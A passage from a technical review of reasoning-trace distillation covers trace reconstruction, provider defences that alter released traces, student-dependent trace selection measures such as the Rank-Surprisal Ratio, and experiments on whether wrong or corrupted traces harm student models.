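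*Stepwise-Querying* gets more text from the teacher itself. The teacher first gives a candidate answer and a brief list of steps. The developer then sends a separate query for each step, which includes the problem and the whole list, and asks the teacher to derive that step, check it and correct any error. The developer joins the expanded steps and drops solutions with unresolved contradictions. For √((*x* − 1)²) = 2, a teacher might first answer 3. If asked to explain that answer, it could correctly show that 3 satisfies the equation, but if asked to derive each step and cover every case, it should also find −1.

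With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, the method raised a Qwen student's score on MATH-500 from 70.9% to 79.3%. Training on explanations that the teacher wrote in a single call gave 75.3%. Across two teachers, two students and four tests, the method scored highest in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published alternatives. These scores do not show how much of the hidden reasoning's value the method recovers, because the single-call explanations are not the teacher's hidden traces. Asking about every step separately may also produce longer text, and the extra length alone could improve the student's scores.

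Some reconstructions are even better training data than the originals. On several tests, students trained on Shen and colleagues' reconstructions matched or beat students trained on the teacher's real traces. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a few cases. They suggest that reconstruction removes R1's dead ends, though the reconstructed trace they print still doubles back to look for other possibilities.

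The reconstruction models could see the answer, as could the writers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The models may have avoided the same damage because they had learned to imitate traces written without access to the answer.

### Traces altered to teach badly

A provider can also publish reasoning that it has altered to make copying harder. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, did this by blending the teacher's next-token probabilities with those of a small stand-in for the student:

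$$\pi_{\text{released}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the small model gives it 0.2. With γ = 0.65, the setting for grade-school problems, the released probability is about 0.40. The blend suppresses the choices that most distinguish the teacher, the same ones Liu and colleagues tried to collect.

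The teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% on those problems, while that of a student trained on its traces fell from about 57% to 39%. An earlier defence, which steers the teacher away from tokens that would help a student, lowered the student's accuracy to 34% but produced more traces with garbled or repeated text. A model grader, which agreed fairly well with a human rater on a sample of 30 traces, judged the blended traces easier to check.

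Much of the protection disappeared when Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to traces whose training updates would most improve the student's performance on separate problems. The student's accuracy rose from 39% to 49% with blended traces and from 34% to 52% with the earlier defence. A trace's value as training data therefore depends partly on how the developer uses it.

They also examined a defence that rewrites finished traces, whose inventors had reported a student accuracy of only 8.6%. The student did badly because it had almost no reasoning to learn from, as rewriting had cut the median trace in the published data from 240 words to two.

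Hartman and colleagues delete selected sentences from the teacher's reasoning traces and leave its answers unchanged. They first remove expressions of uncertainty, plans and self-checks, starting with the sentences that later parts of the trace attend to most. Students learned less as the number of deletions grew, but the traces also became worse to read. On competition problems, a grader's average rating fell from 4.62 to 4.34 out of 5 after up to five deletions and to 2.56 after up to thirty. On grade-school problems, whose traces are shorter, thirty deletions lowered the rating from 4.89 to 1.06.

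## The view that the best trace depends on the student

Some researchers hold that a trace's teaching value depends on the student. They therefore reject one reason for copying a stronger teacher, that a good trace is good for any student. Suppose a trace solves the course-counting problem by counting all the combinations and subtracting the unwanted ones. A student that already uses this method has nothing to learn from the trace, and a student that cannot yet count combinations may pick up only the layout. The trace should be most useful to a student that can count combinations but has not thought of subtracting.

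The training loss gives this view some support. Training on a trace that the student already predicts well hardly changes the student, while training on improbable tokens changes it a lot. But much of what the student learns from improbable tokens may be unfamiliar wording rather than a new method, so a suitable trace should lie between these extremes.

### Eleven teachers and five students

In January 2026, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* reported a large test of this idea. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times. The researchers then fine-tuned five students on each of the 33 resulting sets, in 165 training runs. All the students were base models, meaning they had no instruction tuning. The table gives each student's accuracy, averaged over four mathematics tests and the three runs for each teacher.

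| Teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (235) | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120) | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Nemotron-Super (49) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
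| QwQ-32B (32) | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (30) | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (20) | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (4) | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

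A teacher's size and accuracy poorly predicted how well its students performed. The smallest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, produced a better student than the 235-billion-parameter model from the same family in all five columns. The most accurate teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, was not the best for any student. The ranking of teachers also varied by student. DeepSeek-R1's traces ranked second for the Llama student but seventh for the smallest Qwen student.

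However, the teachers' rankings varied less between students than the strong form of this view implies. Phi-4's traces were the worst and GPT-OSS-120B's the second worst for all five students. This may partly be due to the choice of models, since four of the students and five of the teachers belong to the Qwen family. Trace length may also have contributed, since the three teachers with the worst average results wrote traces of about 2,500 to 3,800 tokens, while every other teacher averaged more than 8,700.

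### Improbable tokens that still rank high

The simplest measure of how well a trace suits a student is its average surprisal, but choosing the least surprising traces would have led to a mediocre teacher for Qwen2.5-7B. Magistral's traces had the lowest surprisal for that student, at 0.55 per token, and training on them produced a score of only 47.6. Qwen3-8B's traces had a surprisal of 0.65 and produced a score of 52.0, while GPT-OSS-20B's had a surprisal of 1.36 and produced 42.7.

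The researchers therefore added a token's rank, which is 1 plus the number of tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability. A token can have a low probability and still rank second or third if the student's probability is spread over many tokens. Such a token differs from what the student would usually write but is still among its most probable options. Dividing rank by surprisal gives a low number for such tokens.

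Averaging this ratio over a trace doesn't work, because a token the student is almost certain of has a surprisal near zero and the ratio explodes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages ran into the millions. The researchers' solution was to weight each token's ratio by its surprisal. With $r_k$ for the rank of token *k* and $s_k$ for its surprisal, the weights cancel the denominators:

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k \,(r_k / s_k)}{\sum_k s_k} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

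Very unfamiliar tokens cause a different problem, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and one strange token can have an enormous rank. The researchers treat any rank above 100 as 100, which gives the Rank-Surprisal Ratio of a trace *x*:

$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A lower ratio should mean a more suitable trace. The table works it out for three invented traces of four tokens each.

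| Trace | Token probabilities | Ranks | Sum of clipped ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 5.1 |
| Suitable | 0.3, 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 5.00 | 1.6 |
| Too foreign | 0.01, 0.2, 0.001, 0.0001 | 20, 2, 90, 1,400 | 212 | 22.33 | 9.5 |

Without clipping, the last trace would score 68, almost entirely because of one token. If the suitable trace had a fifth token with a surprisal of 0.0000001 and a rank of 1, the plain average of its token ratios would rise from 1.7 to about 2 million, while its score under the final formula would rise only from 1.6 to 1.8.

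Real traces show the same extremes. When GPT-OSS-20B writes "Check no extra trick", Qwen2.5-7B ranks the four words 153rd, 504th, 18th and 1,414th. In a Nemotron sentence that begins "But the problem doesn't mention", almost every token ranks first. QwQ's traces fall in between and had the lowest ratio of any teacher's for this student.

### Which measures predicted the results

For each student, the researchers ordered the 11 teachers' data sets by the ratio and by a dozen other measures, then compared each ordering with that student's actual scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the size of the average correlation over the five students for nine of the measures.

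| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 0.86 |
| Rule-based quality | 0.65 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Average length | 0.53 |
| Model-graded quality | 0.52 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Share of correct answers in the traces | 0.33 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.23 |
| Teacher's size | 0.01 |

Rule-based quality is a crude score that combines a trace's length with how often it contains words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore", but it predicted the results better than the model grader did. The grader was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored each trace for accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation. It gave its highest average score to Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whose traces were only the eighth best for training Qwen2.5-7B.

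The low figure for correct answers is weaker evidence against answer filters than it seems. The share of correct answers varied only from 78% to 86% across the 11 sets, so correctness had little chance to make a difference.

The Rank-Surprisal Ratio's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. With 11 data sets, a correlation of 0.65 for one student is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. All five students learned from the same 11 teachers, so averaging over the students reduces this uncertainty less than running five separate experiments would. The size of the lead also depends on where ranks are clipped. Clipping at 500 instead of 100 gives 0.82, but clipping at 50 gives 0.70, only slightly above the rule-based score.

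When the researchers computed the ratio with Qwen3-14B for every student, instead of with each student itself, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. Most of what the ratio predicts therefore seems to be common to these students.

### Choosing one trace out of 33

The researchers also used the ratio to choose individual traces. For each of the 5,000 problems, they had 33 candidates (three from each teacher), kept the one with the lowest ratio for a given student, and trained that student on the chosen traces. The five students' average score was 51.3, compared with 48.5 when the traces were chosen with the model grader, 47.8 with the rule-based score, 45.1 with the lowest surprisal and 44.0 at random. The model grader beat random choice for every student, by 3.2 to 6.1 points, so it can be useful for filtering traces even though it is a mediocre predictor of the best teacher.

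Part of the gain comes from avoiding bad teachers, since random selection draws more than a quarter of its traces from Phi-4 and the two GPT-OSS models. Selection by the ratio drew between 45% and 77% of its traces from QwQ, depending on the student. Training on QwQ's traces alone gave an average of 50.1, so choosing individual traces added about one point beyond choosing the right teacher. The ratio can at least identify that teacher with little compute. Scoring 5,000 traces took one GPU-hour, compared with 12 for the model grader, and 200 traces per teacher were enough for a stable ranking.

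Discarding wrong answers before applying the ratio did not help (50.7). Training on 55,000 unselected traces gave an average of 52.5, slightly more than training on the 5,000 selected ones, but the effect differed greatly between students. With the larger set, the Llama student's score rose from 28.5 to 41.5, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 78.6 to 72.7. Students also seem to differ in how much data they need.

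Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Students trained on traces selected by the ratio averaged 40.4 on GPQA's science questions, compared with 36.6 for traces selected by the grader and 35.3 for traces selected at random, but the training problems were still mathematical.

A later paper, *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratio weaker support. It used a pool of the same design, again with 5,000 problems and 33 traces for each. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio scored 50.9, higher than the six other existing methods tested, while random choice scored 48.4. On a student with 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio scored 32.4, slightly below random choice at 32.8. That shortfall comes entirely from GPQA, as the ratio averaged 27.5 on the three mathematics tests and random choice averaged 25.6.

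The GPQA scores in this test deserve little weight. Yu, Zhao and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right, which favors students whose answers vary. Five random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 76% of the time.

The results conflict more sharply over which teachers are best. In this test, traces from Phi-4 and the two GPT-OSS models produced some of the best Qwen2.5-7B students, with scores above 65% on the AMC, a mathematics competition, while traces from Nemotron and Magistral produced some of the worst. The January grid had nearly the reverse order for the same student. Nobody has established why, but length is a plausible cause. Compared with random choice, choosing the longest trace for each problem lowered this student's score by seven points in the later test and by almost nothing in the earlier one. A tighter limit on length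 in the later test, whether in training or evaluation, could produce that pattern and would favour teachers that write briefly. If so, a trace's value depends on the training set-up as well as the student.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that estimates how fast the student's loss would fall if it trained on a trace. The measure is higher when the student concentrates its misplaced probability on a few wrong tokens. Suppose the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.2. If the other 0.8 sits on one rival token, a single correction fixes the mistake, and the squared error between the student's probabilities and the right answer is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If the 0.8 is spread evenly over 80 tokens, the squared error is only about 0.65. The traces they selected were less familiar than the rest of the pool, with an average token probability of 0.28 against 0.45. All three models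 tested did best on average when trained on these traces, though each result comes from one training run and the GPQA scores raise the averages.

### When polishing a trace makes it teach less

If the best trace depends on the student, a stronger model could improve a trace's reasoning and still make it less useful. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model as the student. They collected the student's own correct solutions to about 34,000 problems, then made other versions of the data. In some, a stronger model rewrote the student's solutions. In others, it repaired the logic while imitating the student's style. A reward model trained to score solution quality then rated every set.

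| Traces | Perplexity | Reward score | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.52 | 1.47 | 37.1 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 34.1 |
| The data set's original solutions | 1.89 | 1.78 | 31.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.2 from scratch | 2.69 | 1.88 | 30.0 |
| Repaired by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | 1.81 | 38.2 |
| Repaired by a 72B Qwen model in the student's style | 1.46 | 1.37 | 39.1 |

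Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprisal, so 1.52 means a surprisal of about 0.42 per token. In the first four rows, the reward score rises as the student's accuracy falls. Some of the changes behind this pattern look trivial, such as GPT-5.2's rewriting packing formulas more densely and dropping spaces and connecting words that the student relied on.

The last two rows show that repairs help when the style stays familiar. They also complicate the paradox, because the traces that GPT-5.2 repaired in the student's style have the second-highest reward score and the second-highest accuracy in the table. A high reward score therefore does not in itself make traces worse for training. Familiarity does not fully explain the results either, since those traces were less familiar to the student than its own but improved it more.

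The claim that a student's own traces beat a stronger model's holds only for one training method. Qian and colleagues report these accuracies for a variant of fine-tuning that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student gives it. This makes the correction to a token's score proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) instead of the usual 1 − *p*. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the correction shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the student learns almost nothing from unfamiliar text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student scored 23.3 after training on the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch and 22.7 after training on its own. GPT-5.2's rewriting still did harm, as the student scored 19.6 after training on it.

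Other findings also suggest that the best style depends on the student. Wang's Qwen student did better when trained on imitation Qwen reasoning than on Fable 5's own reasoning, and Chandra and colleagues found that students learned more from human solutions after a model had paraphrased them.

### Measuring help without training

Training a student on every candidate set is expensive. A cheaper test asks whether a weak model can use a trace when it appears in the prompt. In March 2026, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, proposed a measure of this kind called transfer utility:

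1. Take a trace that reaches the right answer and cut it off partway.
2. Have a weaker model continue from that point and give an answer.
3. Repeat with longer and longer portions, up to the whole trace.
4. Average the weaker model's accuracy over all the portions.

If $f(k)$ is the accuracy after portion *k* of *m*, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(k)$$

Suppose a weak model is right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the time after each fifth of a teacher's traces, which gives a transfer utility of 0.58. Another teacher that states the answer in its opening lines and then justifies it might get 90% at every point, for a score of 0.90. The measure therefore gives a higher score to the habit that was so damaging in Lee and colleagues' experiment with answer-conditioned traces. To catch this, Roytburg and colleagues add a companion score based on where in each trace the weak model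 first succeeds. The score is lower when those points bunch together than when they are spread evenly.

They tested 12 open reasoning models on mathematics problems, science questions and word puzzles, with two small models as readers. Accurate models often ranked low in transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 82%, but ranked 11th. The least accurate model, a small Nemotron with 49%, ranked first in transfer utility but last on the companion score. DeepSeek-R1 did well on both accuracy, with 77%, and transfer utility, where it ranked third.

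The comparison is unfair to accurate models because Roytburg and colleagues used only the problems each model had solved. A model that solves half the problems mostly solves the easier ones, which the weak reader can also solve. This could explain much of why the small Nemotron ranked first. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.47, which could easily arise by chance with 12 models.

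The comparison with reward models avoids this issue because it uses 902 problems that all 12 models solved. Among these correct traces, the scores of two reward models had almost no correlation with transfer (about 0.05). A reward model may therefore be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones but not identify which correct trace helps a weaker reader.

Roytburg and colleagues also found that the two readers ranked the teachers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.55. The rankings differed more between tasks. Those for mathematics and science were similar (0.66), but the average correlation over all pairs of tasks was 0.17. QwQ, for example, came third on word puzzles and tenth on mathematics.

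Transfer utility measures how much a trace helps a model that has it in context, and Roytburg and colleagues warn that the benefit from fine-tuning may differ. A weak model can copy an answer from its prompt without learning anything it could use on the next problem. The transfer utility rankings loosely agree with the January grid, which includes six of the same models (one in a different version). The three with the lowest transfer utility, Magistral and the two GPT-OSS models, were also the worst teachers on average. Six models are too few to show that measuring transfer utility, which takes less compute, can replace training.

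### Building traces from the student's own attempts

Choosing among existing traces doesn't help if none of them suits the student. *Beyond the Answer*, from October 2026, describes a method that starts from the student's own drafts. The student makes four attempts at a question that comes with supporting documents, and the method chooses one. A stronger model then revises that draft against the documents. If the draft's answer is wrong, the method also gives the stronger model the right answer so it can repair the draft. A frozen copy of the student then reads each version and answers the question. Of the versions that lead the copy to the right answer, the method keeps the one that makes it assign that answer the highest probability.

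The baseline for teaching value is training on the same examples with the traces removed, which can be hard to beat. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered exactly after training on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The other two tests are similar, but the model did not train on them.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
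|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The student's drafts, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Traces chosen by the Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the student's draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Revised or repaired drafts | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On MuSiQue, training on the best traces scored only about two points higher than training on answers alone, a difference that could be noise with 1,000 test questions. On 2Wiki, the gain was more than 20 points. The advantage of starting from the student's draft also appeared mostly on 2Wiki, where rewriting without the draft lowered the score by 20 points. A developer who looked only at MuSiQue, the test closest to the training data, would have concluded that reasoning traces hardly matter. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio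 also did reasonably well, which is some evidence that it works outside mathematics.

The frozen copy's check has the same weakness as transfer utility, because a trace that only states the answer is likely to pass. The copy also receives the question and documents, so it may find the answer without using the trace.

In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (November 2026) look more closely at where the student goes wrong. They have the student attempt each problem five times, then classify its errors as stubborn (it keeps giving the same wrong answer), inconsistent (its wrong answers vary) or occasional slips. The teacher then writes five corrections of one failed attempt, following instructions that depend on the type of error. Each correction keeps the sound part of the attempt and continues from the first mistake.

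Among the corrections that reach the right answer, the method picks the one the student would be most likely to write, measured by the average log-probability the student gives to the first eight sentences after the mistake. Suppose the student works out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58. One correction changes the 58 to 68 and gets 408. Another switches to 20.5² − 3.5², which also gives 408. Both are valid, but the student would give the first a much higher probability, so the method keeps it. The score leaves out later sentences because, once the reasoning is correct again, the student can easily predict most of them, whichever correction they come from.

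Selecting corrections by scoring only their first eight sentences brought modest gains. A Llama student averaged 79.0% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 77.3% when the score covered the whole correction and 76.6% when a correct candidate was chosen at random. For a second student, the gain over random choice was one point. Tailoring the instructions to the type of error mattered more. Without it, the Llama student averaged 72.9%, and scoring only the first eight sentences gained half a point over scoring the whole correction.

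*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* describes another method that uses only the start of a trace. It measures the loss of slightly altered copies of the model on the first 100 to 1,000 tokens of each example, and uses those losses to select hard and varied examples. It improved accuracy by up to 1.7 points over earlier methods while processing 91% fewer tokens.

Zhu and colleagues choose the most probable continuation, while the January study found that the most probable traces teach little. The two results are compatible because they concern different candidates. Every correction in the November method starts where the student failed, so even the most probable one addresses something the student got wrong. In a pool of complete solutions by other models, the most probable trace may contain nothing new to the student.

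## Does wrong reasoning in the data harm the student?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether errors in the traces harm the student. We would expect harm, because fine-tuning pulls the student towards false steps as strongly as towards equally unlikely true ones. In practice, some students learn almost as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones, while others end up worse than before training. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers corrupted: the final answer, the steps, or the link between a trace and its problem.

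### Traces with wrong answers

In the broadest test, from October 2026, Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned four student models on either the 22,222 solutions with correct answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. Averaged over two versions of the training loss, the students trained only on wrong answers gained 94.7% as much on five mathematics tests as those trained only on correct answers.

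*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a larger student and about 4,600 long traces. Chandra and colleagues made one on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 2. The table shows accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning. The last column is the gain from wrong-answer traces divided by the gain from right-answer traces.

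| Student and test | Before training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 56.7 | 66.3 | 63.1 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 0 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
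| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0 | 38 | 21 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0 | 34 | 18 | 53% |

The first four rows come from Yu, Liang and colleagues. The fifth comes from Li and colleagues, who describe their student's score as only 3.2 points lower. But right-answer traces had raised that score by only 9.6 points, so the loss is a third of the gain. The loss is also uncertain, because three problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024 account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

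An example from Yu, Liang and colleagues suggests why their students lost so little. The problem asks for the product of the fractions 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. A sound solution simplifies them to 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on up to 502/501, cancels, and gets 502. The wrong trace uses the same correct method but starts and ends one fraction too late, so it gets 503/2. They acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are near misses of this kind by a competent teacher, so the result applies mainly to local slips.

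They argue that students learn methods rather than facts from such traces, for example how to break a problem into parts. The Qwen3-4B student solved about 13% of its training problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong answers to them. A student that had memorised those answers would have got worse. Another student with 8 billion parameters gained about as much from traces for 444 problems it could already solve as from traces for 3,000 random problems.

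Adding wrong traces can also help when right traces are scarce. A student trained on only 512 right traces averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for each right one raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew.

Wrong traces do more harm in Countdown than in mathematics. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem often follows several correct steps, but a failed Countdown trace never ends in a working combination, and finding one is the whole task.

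### Wrong model solutions against right human ones

In a better-known comparison, published in December 2025, Chandra and colleagues trained students either on correct solutions written by people or on wrong-answer traces by Gemma-2-27B-IT. Students often scored higher with the wrong-answer traces. On grade-school problems, a small Gemma student scored 40% with the wrong-answer traces and 29% with the human solutions, and a Llama student scored 59% and 39%. On short programming tasks, three students scored 3 to 17 points higher with the wrong-answer traces, and on competition mathematics, two Gemma students scored two points higher.

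These results are weak evidence about the effect of correctness, because the two sets also differ in style. When Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the 2-billion-parameter student's score on competition problems rose from 17% to 20%, and the 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%. The larger student scored higher with the paraphrased solutions than with any other set, including Gemma's own traces that reached the right answer.

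The human solutions were also a weak baseline. After training on them, the small Gemma and Llama students scored 17% and 19% on competition problems, the same as before training with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues also report each student's best test score from any point in training, which inflates every score.

Comparing traces with right and wrong answers from the same teacher is a better test of the effect of correctness. Students trained on right answers scored two to six points higher on programming and, for the Gemma students, on competition mathematics. On grade-school problems, those trained on right answers scored one or two points lower, although the training sets had only 594 examples each.

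### Traces with corrupted steps

Traces with wrong answers still contain plenty of good reasoning, so Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained the small Gemma student on different mixtures of these solutions and traces with right answers.

| Share of wholly flawed traces | Accuracy on competition problems |
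|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained student scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training on nothing but flawed traces made it worse. Familiarity cannot explain the decline, because the student's loss at the start of training was similar on the wholly flawed set (0.59) and the right-answer set (0.57), yet the final scores differ by 15 points. The soundness of the steps therefore matters when the style stays the same.

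Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion, stated in their subtitle: "Structure, not content, is what matters!" They took correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and damaged them in two ways. To damage the content, they replaced digits at random, which can produce lines such as "1 + 1 = 3". The student averaged 56.7 before training, 66.3 after training on intact traces, 64.2 with half the digits replaced and 62.0 with 70% replaced. To damage the structure, they shuffled steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the worked solution after each trace intact.

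| Change to the steps | A third of steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Students trained on shuffled traces or replaced steps learned the phrases of careful reasoning but not the connections between steps. After training on fully shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps introduced a second case without a first.

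The slogan is too strong, however. When Li and colleagues replaced every digit, the student's score fell to 2.7, far below its score before training, so content evidently matters a great deal once enough of it is replaced. Shuffling the steps also damages more than structure, because a step becomes invalid if it comes before a result it relies on.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The frequency of correct digits may explain why the student could still learn when 70% of digits were random but not when all of them were. At 70%, the correct digit still appears in its place 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged, plus a tenth of the 70% randomized), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies will still rate the correct digit highest, provided it can work out what that digit should be. If every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the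 student cannot learn which is correct. Random errors like these partly cancel out over thousands of traces, but errors that follow a rule do not.

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) draws a related distinction between static and dynamic noise in tasks that an algorithm can solve. Static noise, such as random digits, alters a finished trace, while dynamic noise enters as the trace is being computed and spreads to later steps. Fine-tuned models tolerated high levels of static noise but struggled with dynamic noise at much lower levels.

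In November 2026, Misra, Vinod and Dai published a larger test of errors that spread to later steps, in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They collected mistakes that a model had made on GSM8K's grade-school problems and sorted them into six types, including wrong operators, invented numbers and forgotten steps. A program then inserted one type of error into correct solutions and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, 6 students have both brown eyes and black hair, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and two thirds of the class have brown eyes. The correct trace computes 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. The forgotten-step version drops the division by 2, so the second line becomes 12 × 3 = 36.

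The corrupted training sets varied in the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted traces, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. Including the clean set, there were 361 training sets for OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. With two attempts allowed per problem, the model's accuracy was 43.61% after fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, to an average of 13.80% when every trace was corrupted.

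That is far more harm than Yu, Liang and colleagues found, even though their teacher's mistakes also spread to the final answer. One likely reason is that the inserted errors are systematic. In a fully corrupted set, every trace has the same type of mistake in the same position, so a student can learn to drop a step or swap an operator as reliably as it would learn the correct method. The results for the separate error types fit this explanation. The invented numbers, which the program drew at random from 1 to 1,000, are the hardest errors to predict, and they did harm more slowly than the other types. The students' size may also matter, and so may the length of the solutions, which are so short that one mistake spoils a large part of the text.

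An error in the first equation also did more harm than one in the last, presumably because it corrupts more of what follows. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, even more than wrong reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Wrong reasoning followed by the right answer did the least. The test scores only the final answer, so a student that has learned to write a wrong answer after correct reasoning gets no credit for the reasoning.

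### Traces that belong to another problem

Some researchers have paired intact traces with the wrong problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each trace was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. For one training set, they swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's log.

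Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (September 2026) did the same with computer-generated arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. A typical problem gives the number of animals in each marsh and the number of organs in each animal, and asks for a total. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, and 21 + 18 = 16. The generator records which quantities each step needs, and a program uses this record to check the traces. The students, with 124 million parameters, trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were also tested on problems with up to 23.

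| Training traces | Mazes of the training type | Arithmetic, 1–15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| From other problems | 83.3 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | – | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | – | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |

In the mazes, irrelevant logs were as good as correct ones and far better than none. In arithmetic, the swapped traces added nothing, since the student trained on them scored 81.7% and the student without any traces did better. The 81.7% average is high because most of the problems are short. The swapped-trace student solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. On problems with 23 operations, it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would be right about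 15% of the time.

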